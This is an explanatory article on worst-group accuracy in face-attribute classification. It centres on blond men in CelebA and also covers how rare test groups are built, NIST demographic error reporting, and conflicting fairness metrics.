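# Worst-group accuracy on rare attribute combinations in face datasets: blond men in CelebA

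## The CelebA face dataset and the blond-hair task

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. To compute its worst-group accuracy, researchers divide the test images into groups, measure accuracy on each, and report the lowest figure. This score is useful because a classifier can have high overall accuracy even if it mislabels most images of one uncommon kind. A standard example uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. A model trained on it to detect blond hair can reach about 95% accuracy overall and still miss more than half of the blond men.

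CelebA (short for CelebFaces Attributes) is a public collection of labelled face photographs from the mid-2010s. Researchers still use it routinely. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists it among four widely used benchmarks for testing whether models fail on rare attribute combinations. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026), which is about optimisation algorithms rather than faces, uses the blond-hair task as one of its test cases.

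### The images and their labels

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA together with a system for recognising facial attributes. CelebA's photographs come from CelebFaces, an earlier set of celebrity faces. The dataset contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, about twenty per person, according to its official page, MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*. The images come from the internet, and MMLAB, a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, permits only non-commercial research with them.

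Each image is labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as Eyeglasses, Smiling, Bald, Young and Attractive. Four of them concern hair colour: Black_Hair, Blond_Hair, Brown_Hair and Gray_Hair. Each colour has its own label, so "not blond" covers black, brown and grey hair as well as bald heads.

Liu and colleagues wrote only that "a professional labeling company" supplied the eight million answers. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) adds details from an email exchange with Ziwei Liu, the first author of the CelebA paper. Fifty paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, did the work over three months. If each image had only one annotator, each person labelled roughly 4,000 images and made about 160,000 yes-or-no decisions. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) reported that they found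 no description of how the annotators arrived at their answers and no estimate of how accurate the answers were.

The blond-hair task uses two of CelebA's 40 attributes, Blond_Hair and Male. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classes Male as objective and Blond_Hair as semi-subjective, meaning that observers may interpret it differently. Consistent with this, two annotators working for Wu and colleagues independently labelled the same 1,000 images and disagreed about Male on 23 images and about Blond_Hair on 101.

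The Male label records how someone classified a face from its visual appearance, as Park and He (2026) point out in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*. Even when annotators agree, the label is not evidence of the person's biological sex or gender identity, and its two values exclude anyone who fits neither. In work on this task, "men" and "women" are shorthand for those two values.

### How a classifier learns from the images

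A modern image classifier is usually a neural network, which calculates a probability for each category, here "blond" and "not blond", from the pixel values of a photograph. The result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with the labels on a set of example images.

To adjust them, the training program needs a measure of how bad each output is, which is the job of a loss function. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, write out the usual choice, cross-entropy, for a problem with $C$ categories:

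$$L = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} y_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to category $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for every other. The terms for the incorrect categories are zero, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct category. If the network gives "blond" a probability of 0.99 for a photograph labeled blond, the loss is about 0.01. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so the loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for an undecided answer.

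Standard training looks for the weights that make the average of these losses as small as possible. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM; "risk" is the statistician's word for expected loss, and "empirical" means that the average runs over the images actually at hand. With $n$ training images $x_i$, their labels $y_i$ and weights $\theta$, the rule is:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

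where $\ell$ is the loss on one image. Each image has the same weight in the sum. The Male label appears nowhere in the formula: the network receives the photograph and the blond-hair label and nothing else.

No one can solve this minimisation exactly for a large network, so the program approaches a solution in small steps. It draws a batch of images, computes their loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch. One pass through all the training images is an epoch.

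A large network can memorise its training images, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore divide a dataset into three parts, or splits. The program fits the weights on the training set. The researcher then compares settings and stopping times by their scores on the validation set, which is called model selection, and measures the chosen model on the test set, which should not have influenced any earlier decision.

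Liu and colleagues divided CelebA by person, so no one appears in more than one split. The first 8,000 people supplied about 160,000 images for training the team's networks. The next 1,000 supplied about 20,000 images, which the team used to train a second-stage classifier and which have since become the validation set. The remaining people, roughly 1,000, supplied about 20,000 images for testing. CelebA has about twenty photographs of each celebrity, so a random division of images would have put many of the same faces in both the training and test sets. A network could then have scored well by recognising a person and predicting the hair colour seen in their training photographs.

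### From one attribute to four groups

Liu and colleagues reported one accuracy figure per attribute. For Blond_Hair, their system reached 95%, against 80% for FaceTracer, an older method they ran for comparison. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whose hair the system misclassified.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set up the task in the form that later work has followed. They kept the official splits, used Blond_Hair as the target (the label to predict), and chose Male as the spurious attribute. A spurious attribute correlates with the target label in the data but isn't part of what the label means. The term can mislead, because the correlation is real. Women in CelebA are labeled blond much more often than men. But a detector that relies on signs of gender will make mistakes on people who don't fit this pattern, such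 as blond men.

A group, in this setting, is the set of all images that share one combination of target label and spurious attribute. Two labels and two attribute values give four groups. Sagawa and colleagues called the two hair classes "blond" and "dark", although the second contains every image without the blond label, whatever the actual hair colour. Chakraborty and colleagues give the counts for all three splits:

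| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| All images | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Blond men, the minority group in this task, make up 0.85% of the training images. For each image of a blond man, there are more than 16 of blond women and about 48 of non-blond men.

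In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) express the correlation between gender and blond hair as the share of each gender with the blond label. In the training set, 24.2% of women (22,880 of 94,509) and 2.0% of men (1,387 of 68,261) have the label, compared with 14.9% overall.

In CelebA, gender predicts hair color more reliably for men than for women, since 98% of men are not blond, compared with three in four women. Hair color predicts gender well only for blond images, 94% of which show women. The non-blond images are split almost evenly between women and men.

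The test set has similar proportions, with 20.2% of its women and 2.3% of its men blond. Some difference is expected because all of a person's photographs go into the same split.

### Worst-group accuracy and the result that made the task known

Once each test image has a group, the score follows directly. *NeuronTune* (2025) gives the usual notation, in which a group is a pair $g = (y, a)$ of a class label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$. Write $\mathcal{D}_g$ for the test images in group $g$ and $|\mathcal{D}_g|$ for their number. The accuracy of a classifier $f$ on that group is the share of its images that $f$ classifies correctly, and worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the smallest such share:

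$$\text{Acc}(f, \mathcal{D}_g) = \frac{\text{number of images in } \mathcal{D}_g \text{ that } f \text{ classifies correctly}}{|\mathcal{D}_g|}$$

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \, \text{Acc}(f, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

Average accuracy is the share of all 19,962 test images that the classifier gets right, so large groups dominate it. The classifier receives only the photographs at test time, and the researcher uses the Male labels afterwards to sort its predictions into groups.

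Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy for every possible mix of the four groups, as long as accuracy within each group stays the same. If a new collection draws a share $q_g$ of its images from each group, the classifier's accuracy on it is the weighted average $\sum_g q_g \, \text{Acc}(f, \mathcal{D}_g)$. This average cannot fall below the lowest group accuracy, and it equals that value when every image comes from the worst group. The bound is not guaranteed for collections whose blond men look different from CelebA's, for example because the photographs are amateur snapshots.

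The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy. It need not be the smallest group, and a change in training can change which group it is. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) describes blond men in CelebA as both the least represented group and the one that typically has the lowest accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a baseline model with ERM, the ordinary method, to compare with group DRO, which aims to lower the loss of whichever group is doing worst. They started with ResNet50, a standard image network already trained on other images, and trained it for 50 epochs in batches of 128. The model classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, almost exactly the level Liu and colleagues had reported five years before, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

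The test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 41.1% means the model recognised 74 of them as blond and missed 106. Guessing between the two labels at random would have identified about 90.

The same paper applied ERM to two other problems. For Waterbirds, the researchers pasted birds onto water or land backgrounds, and the model had to tell water birds from land birds. Average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On MultiNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%. CelebA had the widest gap of the three, at nearly 54 percentage points, and unlike Waterbirds, it used pictures the researchers had not assembled themselves.

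The 41.1% figure comes from one training recipe, and other recipes give different results. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM after a single epoch, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 25.0%. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, a common way to reduce memorisation, it was 37.8%. Average accuracy stayed high in both cases.

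## How test sets for rare attribute combinations are built

Sagawa and colleagues formed the group of 180 blond men in the CelebA test set by sorting existing images by two of their labels. Partitioning a test set this way requires no new pictures. Researchers can also resample a dataset until its groups have the sizes they want, or collect photographs of the people they want to test on.

### Partitioning an existing test set

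A researcher partitioning a test set first chooses the target label. Accuracy measures how often the model's predictions match that label, so people who look at the same photograph should mostly agree on it.

The next step is to choose a second attribute, which must be labeled for every test image and should correlate with the target in the training data. Without that correlation, a classifier gains little by relying on the attribute. In *Bias Mimicking*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2022) found that CelebA's Smiling and Black_Hair labels were too weakly related to gender to affect performance much, so they discarded training images until each label correlated strongly with gender.

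Crossing the two labels gives the set of groups, $\mathcal{G}$, and the researcher then counts the images in each group in each split. The training count shows how rare the combination is in the training data. The validation count limits how reliably researchers can use that group's score to choose settings, and the test count limits the precision of the final result.

When a dataset has no examples of a combination, researchers can create test images for it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, used a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the cancerous ones, had coloured patches stuck to the skin. A classifier could learn that a patch means "benign", and the collection had no photographs that could reveal the mistake. To test for it, they used a program to paste patches onto photographs of cancerous lesions, which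 gave them 821 test images for the missing group.

Last, the researcher has to decide whether the smallest group is large enough to score. In a group of $n$ test images, each image changes accuracy by $100/n$ percentage points, which is 0.56 points in a group of 180 and 11 points in a group of nine. Even in the group of 180, the confidence interval is several times wider than 0.56 points. Several images may also show the same person, and these provide less evidence than the same number of images of different people.

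### Men with heavy makeup

Several research teams have used CelebA's Heavy_Makeup label as a target, with gender as the second attribute. The rare combination is men with heavy makeup. Qraitem and colleagues found nine such images in the test set of one of these earlier benchmarks, by Youngkyu Hong and Eunho Yang.

They couldn't tell by eye whether four of the nine images showed heavy makeup. Three of the remaining five showed the same person from different angles, so the clear cases came from at most three people. If all four doubtful labels were wrong, a classifier that judged every face correctly would score 5 out of 9, or 56%.

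Qraitem and colleagues also checked the heavy-makeup label on a larger sample of 200 image pairs, balanced by gender. In each pair, one face was labelled as wearing heavy makeup and the other was not, and three annotators picked the face with heavy makeup. On average, their choices contradicted CelebA's labels 32.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The label is therefore noisy for the whole task, not just for men. Qraitem and colleagues concluded that results on it would be unreliable and left it out of their experiments.

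The count of nine comes from Hong and Yang's split, which used CelebA's validation images for testing. Qraitem and colleagues tested on the official test set instead. A different split would change the count but wouldn't make the label any clearer. Blond men are a more reliable test group than this group because there are twenty times as many images and annotators find the label easier to apply.

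### Resampling to chosen sizes

Partitioning keeps the dataset's existing group sizes, while resampling changes them, usually by discarding images from the large groups. In *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) built a version of CelebA this way and called it CelebA\*.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues built a smaller version of CelebA because they wanted two minority groups instead of one and didn't want to process all of CelebA with CLIP, a large model that matches images to text. Its training set has 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men, 100 blond men and 100 non-blond women. The validation and test sets each contain 100 images per group.

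When test groups are equal in size, each counts equally toward average accuracy. If a model scores 50% on one of four equal groups, its average cannot exceed 87.5%. A standard classifier that Yazdan Parast and colleagues trained on CLIP's image features scored 50.0% on its worst group in CelebA\* and 74.5% on average. Their standard model for ordinary CelebA, which used a different network, scored only 30.6% on its worst group but 95.8% on average.

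Computing accuracy for each group and averaging the four results weights the groups equally without discarding any test images. Qraitem and colleagues report this average as "unbiased accuracy". It estimates the same quantity as average accuracy on a balanced test set. CelebA\* includes only 100 of the 180 blond men, so each of those images accounts for one percentage point of the group's accuracy.

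Resampling the training set has a larger effect, because it changes the correlation that a model can learn. The table compares four training sets for the blond-hair task, with percentages calculated from the published group counts.

| Training set | Images | Blond men | Women labelled blond | Men labelled blond |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Official CelebA split | 162,770 | 1,387 | 24.2% | 2.0% |
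| Equal hair classes, Yazdan Parast and colleagues | 48,534 | 1,387 | 64.8% | 10.5% |
| Few non-blond women, Le and colleagues | 74,560 | 1,102 | 92.2% | 2.0% |
| CelebA\* | 10,200 | 100 | 98.0% | 2.0% |

The crude rule that women are blond and men are not fits 55% of the images in the official CelebA training set and 98% of those in CelebA\*. A model trained on CelebA\* can therefore reach almost perfect training accuracy using only gender, which isn't possible on the official set. Both problems are called CelebA or something similar, so a worst-group accuracy means little unless the reader knows which training set was used.

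Resampling cannot supply new photographs of the rare group. Waterbirds could include more test images of its rare combinations because its images are composites. It has 56 training images of water birds on land and 642 test images of the same combination. With real faces, extra test images of blond men have to come from elsewhere in the dataset.

Le and colleagues have 285 blond men in their test set and 1,102 in their training set, which add up to the 1,387 in CelebA's official training split. They appear to have taken their test images from that split. If so, the larger test group left a fifth fewer blond men for training. They may also have put the same celebrities in both sets, if they divided the split by image rather than by person.

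### Collecting faces for the purpose

The best-known test set of faces collected to fill rare groups comes from Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 paper *Gender Shades*, which tested how well commercial gender classifiers worked on people with different skin types. Existing collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so splitting one into groups would have left few darker-skinned women to test on.

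Buolamwini and Gebru gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Their choice of countries kept the set roughly balanced by gender and skin type. They labelled each person's gender, and their skin type on a scale from dermatology, then combined the labels into four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Across the three commercial systems they tested, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

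Those error rates describe only products of that time, but the design is still instructive because Buolamwini and Gebru chose the attribute first and then found the people. The resulting collection is fairly small and contains only official portraits of politicians, who face the camera in good light. A system that does well on these portraits may do worse on snapshots.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has far more photographs and uses them to test face recognition programs, which match faces instead of labeling them. The program calculates a similarity score for each pair of photographs and declares a match when the score reaches a fixed threshold. The two errors that matter are false matches, which link photographs of two different people, and false non-matches, which fail to link two photographs of the same person.

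For one-to-one comparisons, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives false match rates for 50 combinations of sex (two), age group (five) and region of birth (five). NIST sets each program's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match overall. It then publishes the lowest and highest group rates and their ratio. Like worst-group accuracy, the highest rate measures performance on the group with the worst result. Each comparison pairs two people of the same sex, age group and region, who are harder to tell apart than two people who differ in all three.

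NIST breaks down false non-matches only by region of birth. It warns that poor photography can create differences between groups in this column, for example when dark-skinned faces are underexposed or nobody adjusts the camera for a very tall or short traveller.

For searches of one face against a large database, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes a coarser scheme, last updated in December 2025. It divides people into eight groups by sex and region of birth (East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe). Age also affects the results, but NIST leaves it out of this comparison. The database holds photographs of about 350,000 people, and the groups range from 10,675 West African women to 94,115 East Asian women.

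NIST used existing visa and border photographs, so its method is closer to partitioning than to the approach of *Gender Shades*, but at a scale academic researchers rarely have. The records don't include detailed ethnicity, so NIST used country of birth as a substitute. To make this substitute more plausible, it selected countries with little recent migration between continents. It also pooled several countries per region to enlarge the samples.

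One of NIST's summary figures compares the worst group with the others. For error rates $e_1, \dots, e_n$ in $n$ groups, it is the highest rate divided by the geometric mean of all of them:

$$\text{MXOG} = \frac{\max_i e_i}{\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} e_i\right)^{1/n}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that all groups have the same error rate. The ratio is relative, whereas worst-group accuracy is absolute, so a program can have a very large ratio and still have high worst-group accuracy if errors are rare in every group. This is one reason to publish each group's error rate too, as NIST does.

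The makeup of the database can also affect a group's error rate. In an example that NIST uses to explain its tables, one program produced false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for European women. This is partly because the database contains more East Asian women, which gives a search more chances to match the wrong face. But it contains only 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so this difference in numbers probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

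The set of search photographs is also uneven, but NIST notes that this imbalance affects only the uncertainty of the estimates. Similarly, having few blond men in CelebA's test set makes the accuracy estimate for them less precise but doesn't bias it.

NIST has reported differences between demographic groups since at least its study of demographic effects (NIST, 2019), which found much larger differences in false positives than in false negatives, according to NIST's announcement. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that these disparities persisted in the latest one-to-one results.

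### How groups multiply

The number of groups grows quickly as the attributes get more detailed. In one analysis from the 2019 study, NIST averaged false match rates over two sexes, five age groups and 24 countries, which makes 240 combinations. An agency with millions of photographs can fill that many groups, but CelebA's test set has too few images.

For yes-or-no attributes the growth is easy to calculate. Each new attribute splits every existing group in two, so $k$ binary attributes and a binary label give

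$$|\mathcal{G}| = 2^{k+1}$$

Combining the blond label with gender gives four groups, and adding pale skin gives eight. Seven attributes combined with the label give 256 groups, with an average of 78 CelebA test images each. Fourteen attributes give 32,768 groups, more than the 19,962 images in the test set, so many groups would have to be empty.

The simplest estimate of the size of a triple combination, such as blond men with pale skin, multiplies the shares of the three attributes together and then by the size of the test set. This assumes that the attributes are independent. The method is already inaccurate for just blond hair and gender, where it gives 1,028 blond men, almost six times the real number.

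A better estimate starts from CelebA's 180 blond men and multiplies by only the rate of the third attribute, pale skin. In the test set of Le and colleagues, 1,378 of 32,554 faces (4.2%) have the Pale_Skin label. At that rate, about 8 of the 180 blond men would be pale. The rate among blond faces is higher, 7.0%, which would give about 13. Either way, the group would be roughly as small as the one Qraitem and colleagues rejected.

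Small groups also lower worst-group accuracy by chance. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on every kind of face, and a test has 100 groups of two images each. If the errors are independent, the classifier has a 1% chance of getting both images in a given group wrong. It has a 63% chance of doing so in at least one of the 100 groups, which would make its worst-group accuracy zero even though it has no weak group.

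Methods that rely on groups during training also become harder to train as the number of groups grows. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested this on a dataset of questions about pictures. Group DRO scored 46.9% with the training data divided into two groups, slightly above the 44.8% of standard training. With 133,328 groups, one for each combination of answer type and main concept, it scored 19.4%. All three scores are mean accuracy on common and rare answers in the same test.

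### Who decides which attribute counts

Researchers can't score every combination of attributes, so they have to choose a few. CelebA's makers first narrowed the options when they chose its 40 attributes. A researcher can split the test set by Pale_Skin, but not by skin type as *Gender Shades* recorded it, unless someone relabels the images. NIST reports regions of birth because its records contain them. Shrestha and colleagues argue that for some tasks no complete list of relevant attributes is possible, and that researchers may discover an important one only years later.

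Male was a reasonable attribute to cross with blond hair, but others could have been used. To test other attributes, Le and colleagues crossed blond hair with seven of them, one at a time. This gave 28 overlapping groups, whereas crossing blond hair with all seven at once would have given 256 separate ones. They used a single classifier with standard training and an average accuracy of 89.4%.

| Second attribute | Worst group | Accuracy | Test images |
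|---|---|---:|---:|
| No beard | Blond, with beard | 37.5% | 64 |
| Male | Blond men | 50.2% | 285 |
| Wearing lipstick | Non-blond, with lipstick | 79.4% | 11,420 |
| Heavy makeup | Non-blond, with heavy makeup | 79.6% | 9,186 |
| Pale skin | Non-blond, pale | 83.5% | 1,048 |
| Big nose | Non-blond, without big nose | 85.8% | not given |
| Young | Non-blond, young | 87.5% | 21,333 |

This classifier's worst-group accuracy ranges from 37.5% to 87.5%, depending on which second attribute is used to define the groups. If the task had used Young, worst-group accuracy would have been two points below the average, and few people would have noticed a problem. The worst group would have been the largest of the four, with about two-thirds of all test images.

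The classifier did worst on bearded blond people. Nearly all of them must be men, so this result overlaps with the one for blond men. The classifier correctly labelled 24 of the 64 bearded people as blond (38%). If all 64 are men, it correctly labelled 119 of the other 221 blond men (54%). This suggests that a beard makes the error more likely, but that the classifier also often fails on blond men without beards.

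The exact figure for beards is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Le and colleagues give 42.3% for the same group and 48.5% for blond men. The two figures for bearded faces differ by almost five points, which amounts to three images. In both sets of results, the two groups stay in the same order and score well below all the others.

The scores in the middle of the table call for more caution because of the training set. Le and colleagues kept only 1,558 non-blond women for training, against 18,417 blond women, so their classifier could learn to treat signs of femininity as evidence of blond hair. It classified only 78.5% of non-blond women correctly. Most faces with lipstick or heavy makeup are women's, so the low scores for non-blond faces with either one probably reflect the same error. Accuracy on these groups would probably be higher with the official training set, which has 71,629 non-blond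 women.

Dividing images by an unhelpful attribute can miss a failure or make it look less severe. When Le and colleagues divided the images by lipstick, the classifier was 82.1% accurate on blond people without lipstick, which looks like a moderate weakness. If the 880 images in that group include all 285 of blond men, about half of which the classifier got right, it was about 97% accurate on the other 595.

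## Why average accuracy hides failures on small groups

Average accuracy can hide a failure on blond men even more than splitting the images by whether the person wears lipstick, because it pools all four groups.

### The average as a weighted sum

Let $n_g$ be the number of test images in group $g$, $N$ the number in the whole test set, and $\text{Acc}_g$ the accuracy on group $g$. Average accuracy is then

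$$\text{Average accuracy} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\text{Acc}_g$$

Dividing CelebA's four test counts (9,767, 7,535, 2,480 and 180) by the total of 19,962 gives the weights:

$$0.489\,\text{Acc}_{\text{non-blond women}} + 0.377\,\text{Acc}_{\text{non-blond men}} + 0.124\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blond women}} + 0.009\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blond men}}$$

If accuracy on blond men falls from 90% to 40%, the classifier misclassifies 90 more of them, and average accuracy drops by 0.45 percentage points.

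A classifier that labels every man non-blond but makes no other errors would get 19,782 images right. Its average accuracy would be 99.1%, but its accuracy on blond men would be zero. A program that always answers "not blond" scores 86.7%, so an average in the mid-eighties is no evidence that a model has learned anything about hair.

The standard classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained had an average accuracy of 94.8%, which means about 1,040 errors. Blond men appeared in 0.9% of the images but accounted for 106 of the errors, or about 10%. Correcting all 106 would have raised the average accuracy only to 95.3%.

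Average accuracy also sets a lower bound on each group's accuracy. A group's accuracy is lowest when the group contains all of the errors. If the average is $A$ and the group's share of the test set is $p$, its accuracy is then $1 - (1-A)/p$, or zero if that number is negative.

| Group | Share of test images | Lowest accuracy possible with a 94.8% average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women | 48.9% | 89.4% |
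| Non-blond men | 37.7% | 86.2% |
| Blond women | 12.4% | 58.1% |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 0% |

An average accuracy of 94.8% is therefore quite informative about the two non-blond groups. It guarantees nothing about blond men, because the average could be as high as 99.1% even if the classifier got all of them wrong. The average would have to reach 99.55% to guarantee that the classifier recognises half of them.

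Reporting accuracy separately for each hair class can still hide failures on blond men. The blond class has 2,660 test images, and 93% of them show women. A classifier that recognises every blond woman but misses every blond man is still 93.2% accurate on blond people.

### Six scores for the same models

*Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) separates two choices in a score of this kind. The base metric is what researchers measure within each group, such as accuracy. The meta-metric is the rule that turns the group results into one number. Worst-group accuracy uses accuracy as the base metric and the minimum as the meta-metric.

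Besides average accuracy and WGA, four other scores are in common use:

- The mean of group accuracies is the "unbiased accuracy" that Qraitem and colleagues report.
- Class-balanced accuracy is the mean of two numbers, accuracy on blond people and accuracy on non-blond people.
- The best-to-worst gap is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest.
- The equal-opportunity gap is the difference in true-positive rates between men and women. The true-positive rate is the share of people labelled blond whom the classifier calls blond. Equal opportunity, as a standard of fairness, requires this gap to be zero.

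The first two should be high and the two gaps should be low. The table applies all six scores to three invented models, using CelebA's test counts. Model A resembles a standard classifier. Model B is somewhat less accurate than A on the large groups but much more accurate on blond men. Model C is mediocre on every group.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women | 97% | 91% | 72% |
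| Non-blond men | 99% | 94% | 74% |
| Blond women | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| Blond men | 45% | 80% | 75% |
| Average accuracy | 96.8% | 91.9% | 73.2% |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 93.8% | 90.8% | 73.9% |
| Mean of group accuracies | 83.5% | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 45% | 80% | 72% |
| Best-to-worst gap (points) | 54 | 14 | 3 |
| Equal-opportunity gap (points) | 48 | 10 | 0 |

Each model comes first on two of the six scores. Model A has the best average and class-balanced accuracy, Model B has the best group mean and WGA, and Model C has the smallest gaps. The model with the lowest group mean is not the one with the lowest WGA.

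Model A has higher class-balanced accuracy partly because the blond class contains so few men. It correctly classifies 81 of the 180 blond men, compared with 144 for Model B, but is still slightly more accurate on blond people overall (89.8% against 89.3%).

The equal-opportunity gap misses a different kind of failure, errors on people who aren't blond, because it compares only the two blond groups. A program that called everyone blond would have a gap of zero.

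Rules for measuring fairness also conflict on trained models. Monnier and colleagues trained seven standard models to predict income from census data and compared their true-positive rates across ten groups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest by at least one rule. One model was the fairest when judged by its largest gap between any two groups, but the most biased by every rule that counted the gaps above a threshold.

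The rules tend to disagree more as the number of groups grows. Monnier and colleagues ranked 1,000 random sets of group results by several rules and compared the rankings. The correlations between rankings, where 1 means identical order, ran from 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. This suggests that the choice of rule matters less for the blond-hair task, which has four groups, than for a detailed demographic audit with more, although random numbers may not resemble the results of real classifiers.

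### The case for the minimum

The main argument for WGA is that, as described earlier, overall accuracy cannot fall below it when only the group proportions change. Checking the four group accuracies is therefore enough to guarantee a minimum overall accuracy for any mix of the groups.

Average accuracy predicts performance only for the mixture of groups in the test set. If the other three groups kept their present proportions relative to one another, Model B would have a higher average than Model A once blond men made up more than about 13% of the images. Someone who doesn't know the future mixture can't tell from CelebA's average which model will do better, but WGA gives the lowest average each model could have, which is 80% for Model B and 45% for Model A.

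The second argument for WGA is that, unlike a gap, it can't be improved by lowering accuracy on a better-off group. If Model B's accuracy fell to 80% on every group, its best-to-worst gap would shrink from 14 points to zero without any improvement for blond men, and WGA would stay at 80%. In practice, some methods meant to make classifiers fairer have lowered accuracy for everyone.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) connects this to an older debate about distributive justice. Most fairness metrics are based on equality, meaning the same performance for every group. Sufficientarianism instead requires that everyone have enough. For a classifier, that could mean that accuracy exceeds some cut-off $c$ in every group, which is equivalent to WGA exceeding $c$.

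### Face recognition metrics that disagree

In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) found real models that resemble Model C. They gave pairs of faces to nine open models that accept images and text, and asked for a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the two faces were to belong to the same person. They left one model out of the analysis because it produced only two distinct scores.

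Öztürk and colleagues used two benchmarks. One of them, Racial Faces in-the-Wild, has four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Each group has 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. They measured accuracy by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. To assess fairness, they compared the groups' false match rates at a single threshold, using measures that included the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when all groups have the same rate and approaches 1 when one group has nearly all the false matches.

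The table shows three of the eight models. The last column is calculated from the published differences and ratios between groups.

| Model | Equal error rate | Equal error rate, worst group | Gap in false match rates (points) | Gini coefficient | Highest group false match rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FaceLLM-8B | 29.46% | 35.25% | 47.8 | 0.293 | about 61% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.39% | 39.63% | 16.8 | 0.176 | about 25% |
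| Ovis1.5 | 49.18% | 52.83% | 7.3 | 0.020 | about 80% |

Ovis1.5 had the lowest Gini coefficient of the eight models, and it performed close to guessing. Öztürk and colleagues explain that a model that can't separate matching from non-matching pairs makes similar errors in every group and so appears fair. FaceLLM-8B, the only model trained specifically on faces, had the largest gap in false match rates. It also had the lowest equal error rate in every group, including the African group, where all eight models did worst.

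Even when models are compared on their worst group, the choice of base metric can reverse their ranking. FaceLLM-8B has the lower worst-group equal error rate, but Qwen2-VL-7B has a much lower worst-group false match rate. The equal error rate uses a separate threshold for each group, while the false match rate uses one threshold for all groups. Qwen2-VL-7B probably achieved its low false match rate by rejecting more genuine pairs.

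These models are far less accurate than dedicated face recognition systems, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about products in use. Accuracy and equality also did not always conflict in the study. On the other benchmark, IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B had the lowest overall error (5.13%) and false match rates for men and women that differed by only 0.1 points.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) also reports conflicting metrics in face recognition, but this is weaker evidence because the study grouped people by the first letter of their names. In the published example, accuracy, false positives and false negatives also all rank the four groups in the same order.

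The 2024 international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers differences in biometric performance between demographic groups. According to Öztürk and colleagues, it calls for reporting each group's error rates, along with the differences and ratios between groups, and doesn't prescribe a single fairness score. NIST has concluded that no existing metric covers every aspect of fairness, as *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes.

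### Objections and replies

A common complaint about WGA is that it discards the results for every group but one. The version of Model B with 80% accuracy on all groups would have the same WGA as the original but make about 2,400 more mistakes on CelebA's test set. Monnier and colleagues illustrate the problem with four invented sets of results that follow very different patterns but all have a minimum of 0.1 and a maximum of 0.9, and therefore the same largest gap. In one, three groups have the same result and the fourth is far away. In another, the results are spread out evenly.

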